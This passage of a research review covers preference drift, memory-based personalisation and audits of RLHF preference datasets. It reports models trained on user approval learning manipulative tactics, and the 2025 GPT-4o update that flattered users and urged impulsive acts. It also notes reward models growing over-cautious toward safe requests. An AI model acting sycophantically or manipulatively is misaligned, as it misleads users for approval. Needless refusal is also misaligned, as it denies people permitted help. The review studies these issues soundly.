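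Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction too often to be useful. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should limit how this influence happens. One limit they propose is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that the person, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with how things went. On its own, this has the same weakness as final preferences, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would be perfectly satisfied. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including ones on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values. They offer a mathematical sketch but no experiment, and someone would still have to decide how much change is too much.

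*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to populations, where the effect of closely following current values also depends on who influences whom and how fast conditions change.

### Fresh approval and the GPT-4o rollback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained to win users' approval can learn manipulative tactics that standard evaluations may miss. A few months later, OpenAI had trouble using approval as a training signal in ChatGPT.

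On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited such behaviour.

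Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reaction. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

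OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

The episode does not show preference drift. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its account includes no measurements of the same users' preferences before and after. The ratings were also recent, so a method like NS-DPO would have given them nearly full weight. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and people can like an answer that serves them badly. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

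*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a small field study, gives some idea of how immediate and later approval can differ. Eight people rated chatbot conversations soon after having them and again about 44 hours later, when a related email arrived. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence after five tests. The study also had no comparison group to show whether ratings would have fallen anyway when people were asked twice.

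The participants' explanations suggest that they had mostly learned more about the answers. One had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to her colleagues. She had wanted a correct answer from the start, and she lowered her rating after a colleague told her the policy had been repealed.

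## Applying a recorded preference in a different situation

Giving newer judgments more weight doesn't help when a preference is current but the situation is different. Suppose an assistant has stored the fact that its user wants very spicy food. On Monday she is eating alone and asks what to order, so the assistant should suggest something with a lot of chili. On Tuesday she asks the same question, but she is sharing a bowl with a friend who found the table sauce too spicy. A mild soup is now the better answer, although she likes chili as much as she did on Monday.

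If she had lost her taste for chili, the stored preference would be out of date and the assistant should replace it. But she still likes chili, so the assistant should keep the preference. If it deletes the preference after Tuesday's dinner, it will suggest something bland when she eats alone on Wednesday.

Son and colleagues let a response's score vary with the date, but the score can also depend on the situation, which stored pairs rarely record. Suppose someone eats alone at 80 of 100 dinners and shares the other 20. She picks the hot dish at 95% of the dinners she eats alone but at only 10% of the shared ones. A reward model trained without data on who was at the table will estimate that she picks the hot dish 78% of the time, and will score it higher at every dinner. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't separate the two situations.

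### Paired situations

The noodle example is adapted from the benchmark in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026). The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations, based on 45 preferences about food, films, activities, goods, routines and social life. The preference and the request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. The situations differ in, for example, who else is present, who the recommendation is for, and how much time or money the user has.

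GPT-5.5 wrote the requests, the situations and four possible replies for each pair. For the noodles, the replies are:

- **Follows the preference:** Sichuan hot pot at the highest heat, with extra chilies.
- **Departs from it and acknowledges this:** a lighter hot pot at medium heat, with the chili oil kept separate.
- **Departs from it without comment:** a mild beef noodle soup, with chili oil on the side.
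- **Off topic:** check whether a restaurant is still delivering.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, checked that changing the situation changed whether the preference applied. The researchers then gave a Qwen model only the request and the replies. If it picked the reply that followed the preference more than once in three tries, they dropped the pair, because the wording might have given the answer away.

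Lu and colleagues tested eight models on two tasks, choosing a reply and writing one. In both, the model received a list of 16 memories that included the preference, then a situation, up to five unrelated exchanges, and the request. In the choosing task, the model picked one of the four replies. It got a pair right if it picked the reply that followed the preference where the preference applied, and either of the two replies that departed from the preference where it didn't apply. In the writing task, the model wrote its own answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged them. A pair counted as right only if the model used the preference where it applied, ignored it where it didn't, and gave a suitable answer in each situation. The researchers left out pairs in which an answer hedged, for example by suggesting one dish for eating alone and another for company.

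| Model | Chose the preference when it applied | Chose it when it did not | Both choices right | Used it in both written answers | Both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
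| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most models chose a suitable reply more than half the time, but they rarely wrote two suitable answers. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers 72 to 92% of the time.

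One user in the benchmark drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit left for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the house drip coffee. When writing its own answer, however, the model told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another café. The judge failed this answer because it ignored what the user could afford at the counter, but it isn't obviously bad advice for someone so particular about coffee.

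The scoring may also be too strict about compromises. A mild soup with chili oil on the side suits both diners and counts as correct in the choosing task. In a written answer, however, the judge could treat the chili oil as implicit use of the preference, which is enough to fail the pair.

The choosing scores have a different weakness, in that much of the apparent skill in weighing a preference comes from matching a reply to a situation, which a model can do without knowing anything about the user. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, the five models they retested still chose the preference-following reply in 30 to 40% of the situations where the preference applied and only 2 to 3% of those where it didn't. For GPT-6 Astra, the gap between the two rates was 30 points without the memories and 57 with them.

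### What the human checks found

Two people independently checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed on whether the preference applied in 99.25% of the situations, which suggests that the basic distinction is clear to people. In 180 pairs, both agreed with the benchmark about which situation the preference applied to. In another 16, both said it applied to the other situation.

The two checkers agreed much less about which replies were acceptable, marking exactly the same set in only 62.0% of situations. That figure is low largely because it requires a match on all four replies. The checkers agreed on about 88% of individual replies, which would give about 59% agreement on the full set if the replies were independent. Still, both checkers accepted the preference-following reply where it was supposed to be right in only 78.5% of pairs, and in 5% of situations both found no acceptable reply. A model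 could lose points on such items for reasons that have little to do with its use of memory.

Before the check, the researchers rewrote situations in 107 of the 200 pairs, but the models had been tested on the original versions. All 16 reversals were among the rewritten pairs. No human checked the written answers, so the very low scores in the last column depend entirely on the automatic judge.

### When people preferred answers without memory

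PairPref's users are invented, but for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, real people judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, based on their own memories. Participants used ChatGPT to draw up a profile of themselves and added recent events from their lives. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine of these memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. The final dataset has 821 judgments from 87 people.

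| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory helped when it filled a gap in the question. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The answer without memory included a question about what "them" meant. The answer with memory correctly identified "them" as a film trilogy, and the person slightly preferred that answer. Someone else asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory put the main session at noon, when that person is usually most productive, but the person strongly preferred the more general plan written without memory.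 Neither person gave a reason, and the answers also differed in length and detail.

These percentages don't describe everyday use, because a language model picked the 15 questions per person for which memory changed the answer most. The study therefore left out many questions where memory would hardly have mattered.

The researchers then tested how well reward models could predict the 291 judgments in which someone had called an answer "much better". Always guessing the answer without memory would be right 55.0% of the time. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was right 52.9% of the time when given the memories and 58.8% without them. When given the memories, it rated the answer that used them higher in 81% of pairs, while people preferred that answer in 45%. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, was right 58.1% of the time and also chose the answer that used memory too often. An assistant trained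 using either model would probably bring up the user's past more than the user wants.

The researchers' own reward model had an accuracy of 72.8% on people it had not trained on. It combines 12 features of a pair of answers, such as length, number of headings and whether an answer assumes more about the user than the memories justify. Headings and length had the largest weights. With only the three memory-related features, accuracy was 62.5%, and with only the other nine it was 67.0%.

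The 55.0% baseline makes this result look stronger than it is. In these 291 pairs, people mostly preferred the answer without memory when Gemini wrote the pair, and the answer with memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude did. A rule based only on which model wrote the pair would be right about 64% of the time. The reward model's 72.8% accuracy is 9 points above that rule, compared with 18 points above the baseline. The researchers also describe 72.8% as close to how often people agreed with themselves in the three-day retest, but by the earlier calculation a perfect model could reach about 85%.

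### Instructions, sorting and questions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation. When Lu and colleagues tried this in the choosing task, Claude Opus 5 wrongly followed the preference 3.6% of the time instead of 11.5%, but it also followed the preference less often when it should have, 67.6% of the time instead of 76.4%. Seven of the eight models followed the preference less often when it did apply. In the writing task, the instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%. Two other models improved a little, and two did slightly worse.

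A similar instruction worked much better for preferences about tone. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had models write formal messages for users who liked jokes, emoji or nicknames. Without the instruction, ten models applied unsuitable preferences 38 to 86% of the time, for instance by joking in a loan application. With it, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable preferences fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. GPT-5.2's rate of misuse fell from 41.0% to 21.5%. The instruction probably worked better here partly because a loan officer is an obvious cue for formality, whereas a hiccuping friend is a hint that the model has to interpret. The models and scoring also differed, so the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

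Giving the model fewer memories does little to prevent misuse of a preference that is on topic. When Lu and colleagues cut the list from 16 memories to five, misuse rose in four of the five models they tested. Filtering by relevance also fails, because a preference can be relevant where it shouldn't be applied. A classifier labeled the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of the pairs. This was correct, since liking hot food is relevant to any question about what to order. When the classifier was asked separately whether the preference should be applied, its answer was yes in 87.9% of the situations where it should and 25.2% of those where it shouldn't. The gap is 62.7 points, compared with at most 14 points in the models' written answers. This suggests deciding whether to apply the preference before writing the answer, but the researchers haven't yet tested that approach.

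Sorting memories by topic helps more when the irrelevant memory comes from another part of the user's life. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped memories under headings such as health, work and finance. Unrelated memories influenced answers 56.2% of the time without grouping, and grouping lowered this by 8.8 percentage points on average. Models also missed slightly fewer helpful memories. When models saw only the memories most similar to the question, unrelated memories influenced 24.4% of answers, but models failed to use helpful memories 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%.

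A developer can also tell a reward model the user's preferences explicitly. In tests by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, the best reward model chose the response that fitted an invented user 42% of the time with no information about that user, and about 75% with a full profile of some 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. That last figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given the relevant statements. Still, the 25-point gap shows that true but irrelevant information about a person can make a reward model less accurate. Instructions may not help a small model pick out the relevant information. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), when a reward model with half a billion parameters was instructed to pay attention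 to the labels on a user's past choices, its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0% on one dataset and fell from 60.5% to 58.8% on another.

Asking the user would settle many cases, provided that the assistant notices when it needs to ask. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave four models 70 cases in which they had to save a piece of information, use it once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, a model should save "I always prefer dark mode", but it should ask about "make it like last time" if several earlier documents fit. Asking was the right choice in only 12 cases, and the models recognised from zero to nine of these, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right option in 81% of all cases when it named the option and in 53% when it had to call a tool to carry it out, although the prompts also differed. The study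 did not test whether the user's reply led to a better answer. Yoon and colleagues add that questions suit conversations better than automated agents, which people expect to work without interruption.

### From one dataset to another

A developer who downloads a public preference dataset faces the same problem on a larger scale, because its raters judged different prompts and responses for different purposes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models transfer between datasets. They trained each model on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on all three in that group.

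They were mainly interested in *weak-to-strong* training, which imitates people supervising a model more capable than themselves. A small model learns from a dataset's original labels and then labels more pairs, which are used to train a larger model. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on the original labels. These results are the most relevant to reusing stored judgments, and the table shows them for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

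| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 71.3% (UltraFeedback), 67.8% (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 64.7% (UltraFeedback), 61.0% (HelpSteer3) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 73.5% (HelpSteer3), 71.5% (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 70.2% (RAIL), 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 96.5% (RAIL), 92.6% (Anthropic Harmless) |
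| RAIL | 91.1% | 90.2% (Anthropic Harmless), 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

As with Meta's batches, it is safer to compare models on the same test set. The small Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 74.0% on the HelpSteer3 test set and 53.0% on the Anthropic Helpful test set, barely better than guessing. A small model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 69.5% on the Anthropic Helpful test set, so about 5 of the 21 points reflect a harder test and the other 16 or so reflect poor transfer.

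Across Llama and Qwen models, training on the original labels of a dataset other than the one used for testing lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. The loss works out to about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models trained on other datasets did better than the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. More data can't explain that result, since RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets.

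Le and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training, in which larger models are trained on labels produced by a small model. On the dataset used for training, the larger models came within 1.0 point, on average, of models trained on the original labels. On other datasets, they fell 6.4 points short of models trained on the test dataset's own labels. Most of that gap would have remained even if the small model had reproduced the original labels perfectly, so correcting its mistakes could close only a little of the gap.

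The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes training that changes the larger model's internal representation of a response too much. This is meant to preserve general knowledge that training on one dataset might overwrite. ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, close to the 5.2-point shortfall with the original labels. But it didn't work everywhere. A Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that had supplied its labels.

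These results can't show why transfer fails, because prompts, responses and labelling policies all differ between datasets, and Le and colleagues warn that their experiments do not separate these effects. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, Anthropic's raters picked the better of two responses, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Raters could relabel Anthropic's pairs under HelpSteer3's instructions to help separate the effects. If a model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted the new labels much better than the old ones, the labelling policy would be the main cause. If it did no better, the prompts and responses would be the more likely cause.

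## Audits of Anthropic's public preference dataset

The public version of Anthropic's preference dataset, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Several research teams have relabeled pairs from it. Their estimates of how many of the original labels are wrong range from about 15% to 25%, but they don't all define "wrong" the same way.

### How Anthropic collected the data

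Bai and colleagues collected the pairs for a research assistant they described in 2022. They wanted to test training techniques, not to define helpfulness or harmlessness, so they mostly let raters interpret those words for themselves. The raters were US workers on Mechanical Turk, a task marketplace, and freelancers from Upwork. When the team first reviewed the Mechanical Turk workers, about 20 of them had supplied roughly 80% of the data. If that share held throughout, those workers averaged more than 6,000 pairs each, so one person's taste could affect thousands of labels. The team decided which workers to keep based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on how well their labels matched other people's.

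In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so a developer training a harmless model must treat the response they picked as the rejected one. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
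|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if it had just read sample dialogues with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model selecting from (usually) 16 drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A series of chatbots trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time on about 320 test pairs. The team told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with dead links. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response, and the team dropped pairs with the weakest mark. The public files have just two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", so outsiders can't see who judged a pair, when they judged it, or how strong their preference was.

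### What others have used it for

By 2024, people had downloaded the dataset at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models, according to *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024). The dataset is still in use. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a recent Qwen model on it in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a paper from Google.

Some researchers use the dataset for purposes far from Anthropic's. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) uses the human labels as a baseline for feedback from a model with only 125 million parameters. A larger model trained on that feedback could outperform one trained on the human labels, as scored by other reward models.

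### Which values the conversations contain

Obi and colleagues wanted to know which human values a model would learn from the dataset. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for "human value" and sorted the results into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. Agreement was high on the 200 texts that all five labelled (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.85). They used these labels to train a classifier and ran it on the whole dataset, treating the chosen and rejected versions of each conversation as separate texts.

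| Value | Hand-labelled texts | All chosen texts | All rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| Wisdom and knowledge, for deeper understanding | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The other four categories were duty, civility, empathy and well-being, which together made up 29% of the hand-labelled texts. Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on so few examples about justice or well-being will handle these subjects badly, though they concede that the imbalance may not matter for every use.

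The last two columns are almost identical. If raters had systematically favored one of these values over another, the chosen and rejected texts should differ, so the audit mostly describes what people talked about. In one text in the "wisdom and knowledge" category, a user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the assistant replies that the United States military does. The reply doesn't answer the question, but the category fits the request.

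The match may also have a technical cause. The classifier read at most 128 tokens of each text, but prompts in the helpfulness part average 162 tokens by Le and colleagues' count. If the software cut off the end of long texts, as such software usually does, it often removed the two responses that the rater had compared.

The alpha of 0.85 shows that five people could apply the same scheme consistently, but not that the scheme captures what the original raters cared about. The classifier was right in 84% of 500 cases that people checked, and was noticeably weaker on empathy and well-being. Reading the texts also turned up chosen responses that few people would defend. In one, the assistant was asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and it suggested redefining "woman" and using the word "Wombo" instead.

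### People who rated the pairs again

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their own lab re-rate 160 pairs from the dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The raters could also mark both responses as good or both as bad. By majority vote, they preferred the response the dataset marks as rejected in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46.

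Some of the original labels look like plain mistakes. In one example, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions. The rejected response proposed dancing, a hike or cooking together, while the chosen one offered to design a custom board game.

Probably fewer than a quarter of the labels are mistakes. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their own raters disagreed and attributed only 2% to mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds. In one pair, a user wanted a program to read e-books aloud. The chosen response asked about the user's budget and preferred format, and the rejected one named two programs before breaking off. Someone who wants a precise recommendation could prefer the chosen response, while someone in a hurry could prefer the rejected one.

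The "both bad" verdicts are also hard to compare with the original labels. Yeh and colleagues argue that without this option, the original raters had to choose at random. But Anthropic partly guarded against this by dropping the weakest preferences, and a red-teaming worker shown two burglary plans could still sensibly pick the more harmful one. The three re-raters may also have been used to better chatbots. Visitors to Chatbot Arena came to judge unchanged models much more harshly in just over a year.

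In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked a sample of 50 chosen answers to questions and found more than 40% of them inaccurate. This matters to a developer who trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, but it doesn't show that the preference labels are wrong, because an inaccurate answer can still be better than the rejected one.

### Reward models that vote against the labels

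Checking 160,800 pairs by hand is expensive, so most audits use models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the pairs in a different order each time. They defined the *preference strength* of a pair as the average gap between the two scores:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w)-r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

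The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected response supplied one. It was 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical questions about a running plan. About 25% of pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues consider these labels potentially incorrect.

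GPT-4's verdicts followed the same pattern. It agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% on pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

However, the 25% figure restates the reward models' accuracy. Their average score matches the other 75% of labels, and reward models for this dataset typically match about 70 to 75%. An audit of this kind would flag a quarter of the labels even if no rater had made a mistake. For example, suppose 75% of raters always prefer a direct answer and 25% always prefer a clarifying question. The reward models aren't given the raters' identities, so all ten learn to score direct answers about 1.1 points higher, and every label from the second group gets a negative strength.

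Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths fixed the problem. This confirms that the labels conflict with the rest of the data, but the team had selected them for that conflict.

The result of cleaning depended on where the test labels came from. On the original validation labels, the model trained without cleaning did better than those trained on corrected labels. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the uncorrected model overfitting to noise, because the corrected models were steadier on labels from GPT-4. It could equally mean that the uncorrected model had learned more about what Anthropic's raters liked. GPT-4 judged chatbots trained with the corrected reward models to be clearly less harmful and somewhat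 more helpful.

Other researchers have since treated such corrections as fact. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of HH-RLHF's labels because a reward model disagreed with them, then used the resulting labels as ground truth in all its experiments.

### AI arbitrators

A language model can also judge each pair directly. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 four times which response was better, without using the original labels. They accepted its choice if at least three answers agreed and discarded the pair as vague if the answers split evenly. They then tested reward models on the cleaned test sets. On one helpfulness set, accuracy ranged from 25% to 80%. The reward model at 25% did far worse than guessing, so it was probably applying a different standard consistently, or its scores may run in the opposite direction.

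This grading favors reward models that share GPT-4's preferences. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that its own method could similarly bias a benchmark towards models like the one that cleaned it.

Song and colleagues used an AI arbitrator only on pairs that looked suspicious. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They asked a Qwen model to pick the better response, first without help and then with one of the similar pairs and its label as an example. The effect of example j on pair i is

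$$\Delta_{ij}=\log P(y_i\mid x_j,y_j,x_i)-\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here y_i is the recorded choice. If the model gives it a probability of 60% without the example and 20% with it, Δ is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, which suggests that the two labels conflict. The researchers averaged Δ over the 15 examples, compared this average with those of the neighboring pairs, and flagged the 8,500 most unusual pairs. These included pairs with large positive values, which tend to occur when the model initially gives the recorded choice a very low probability.

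Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that conflicted with it most. It judged the label wrong for 32.4% of the flagged pairs, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones, and rejected 3,873 labels in total. If the 14.9% rate holds for the whole dataset, Gemini would reject about 24,000 labels, so the audit found roughly one in six of them.

In the test split, Gemini identified 191 errors. In one conversation, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home. The chosen response suggested a test drive, while the rejected one advised against driving and offered to call an Uber. This choice is hard to justify by any standard. If the conversation came from the red-teaming task, the worker may have forgotten to pick the *more* harmful response.

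Song and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same pairs. All three models agreed on whether there was an error in only 48% of cases. At least two confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The reported rates imply an average kappa of about 0.2 between any two models, well below the 0.46 among Yeh and colleagues' human raters. This is partly because the pairs were unusually contentious.

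Gemini was also instructed differently from the original raters: it was told to rank harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas workers in the helpfulness task had looked for the more helpful and honest response. Song and colleagues count it as an error when a rater prefers a response that asks unnecessary clarifying questions, but Yeh and colleagues treat a very similar choice, in the e-book example, as a difference in criteria.

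As further evidence, Song and colleagues report that three other language models disagreed with the human label on 73 to 83% of the confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of all test pairs. They acknowledge that the models and arbitrators may share biases.

### The effect of cleaning on trained models

Correcting the training labels raised the accuracy of Song and colleagues' model on the original test labels only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96% in one run and 68.55% in another. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini would reverse, the best cleaned version gained 3.5 points, or five pairs. That gain looks real, because a repeat with five runs per version found a similar one. But Gemini also supplied the reversed labels, so the gain shows closer agreement with Gemini, not necessarily higher quality.

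In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 data-cleaning methods. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version of HH-RLHF. A separate reward model scored each trained model's responses, and GPT-4o compared them with responses from a model trained on the original data. The table shows some of the results.

| Treatment of the data | Average reward | Wins or ties against no cleaning |
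|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | – |
| Delete pairs that most of six public reward models dispute | 7.29 | 70.5% |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 69.5% |
| Reverse labels that GPT-4o disputes | 5.77 | 57.0% |
| Reverse labels with the lowest preference strength, as Wang and colleagues did | 5.25 | 52.0% |
| Keep 6,000 complex prompts, whatever their labels | 6.72 | 76.0% |

Deleting disputed pairs generally worked better than reversing them. This makes sense if many disputed labels reflect close calls, because reversing such a label doesn't make it more reliable. The method in the last row had the highest rate of wins or ties without examining the labels, so a better model doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong. The rates also make every method look better because they count ties as successes.

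### New labels from safety rules

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, replaced the human labels with labels based on written rules. They started with 100 safety rules and trained a small model to pick five for each pair of responses, favoring relevant rules on which the two responses differed most. Llama 3 70B scored both responses on the five rules, and the one with the higher average score was labeled as preferred. The table compares reward models trained on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the human labels and with the new ones.

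| Safety test | Questions | Human labels | Rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should not answer | 136 | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 154 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous | 250 | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| Overall | 740 | 91.2% | 93.7% |

The new labels made the reward model better at favoring refusals and worse at recognizing safe requests. With 1,000 pairs, the rule-based version scored 91.6% on safe requests, so adding more of these labels seems to have made it more cautious. About two thirds of the questions call for a refusal. If refusing and answering counted equally, the lead in overall score would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8.

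Rules don't always have this effect. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards led to fewer needless refusals than human labels did. But all of Li and colleagues' rules concern safety, while nearly three quarters of Anthropic's comparisons came from the helpfulness task. For those pairs, the new labels are based on safety, which the original raters weren't asked to judge.

### When a different label is an error

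*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles that raters' judgments can play: extension, evidence and authority. Each role suggests a different test for errors. If raters extend the developer's own judgment, a label is wrong when the developer would have chosen differently. By that test, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers is worrying. If labels are evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is accurate, anyone who can establish the fact can correct them. If raters have the authority to decide what a chatbot should be like, an arbitrator can correct their accidental mistakes but can't overrule their preferences.

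A fairer audit would ask several new raters to judge each pair twice, first under Anthropic's original instructions and then under the new rule. Suppose ten people do this for three pairs:

| Reject the old label under the original instructions | Reject it under the new rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The original rater made a mistake |
| 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The rule has changed |
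| 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Raters' tastes differ, and the new rule settles the matter |

Yeh and colleagues came closest to taking the first step, with three raters who used a version of Anthropic's definitions. A developer who wants a model to follow the new rule has good reason to replace all three labels. Replacing them would probably raise the model's score on a benchmark built around that rule, even though only the first label was a mistake.

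## Correcting, versioning and withdrawing preference datasets

Once an audit finds doubtful labels, a dataset's maintainers can correct it, publish a new version next to the old one, or withdraw it. Several widely used datasets have been revised, with enough documentation to show what changed and whether the changes helped.

### The HelpSteer releases

For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA's first release, people scored single responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Seven months later, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argued that public preference datasets, including NVIDIA's own, need updating as models improve. Its raters scored two responses to each prompt and also compared them, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published the comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then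 collected comparisons of newer responses, using specialists for science, coding and languages other than English.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 37,120 responses | 21,362 responses | 9,125 pairs, including ties | 40,476 pairs, including ties |
| Raters | About 200, in the US | About 1,000, in the US | Same collection | Over 6,400, in 77 countries or regions |
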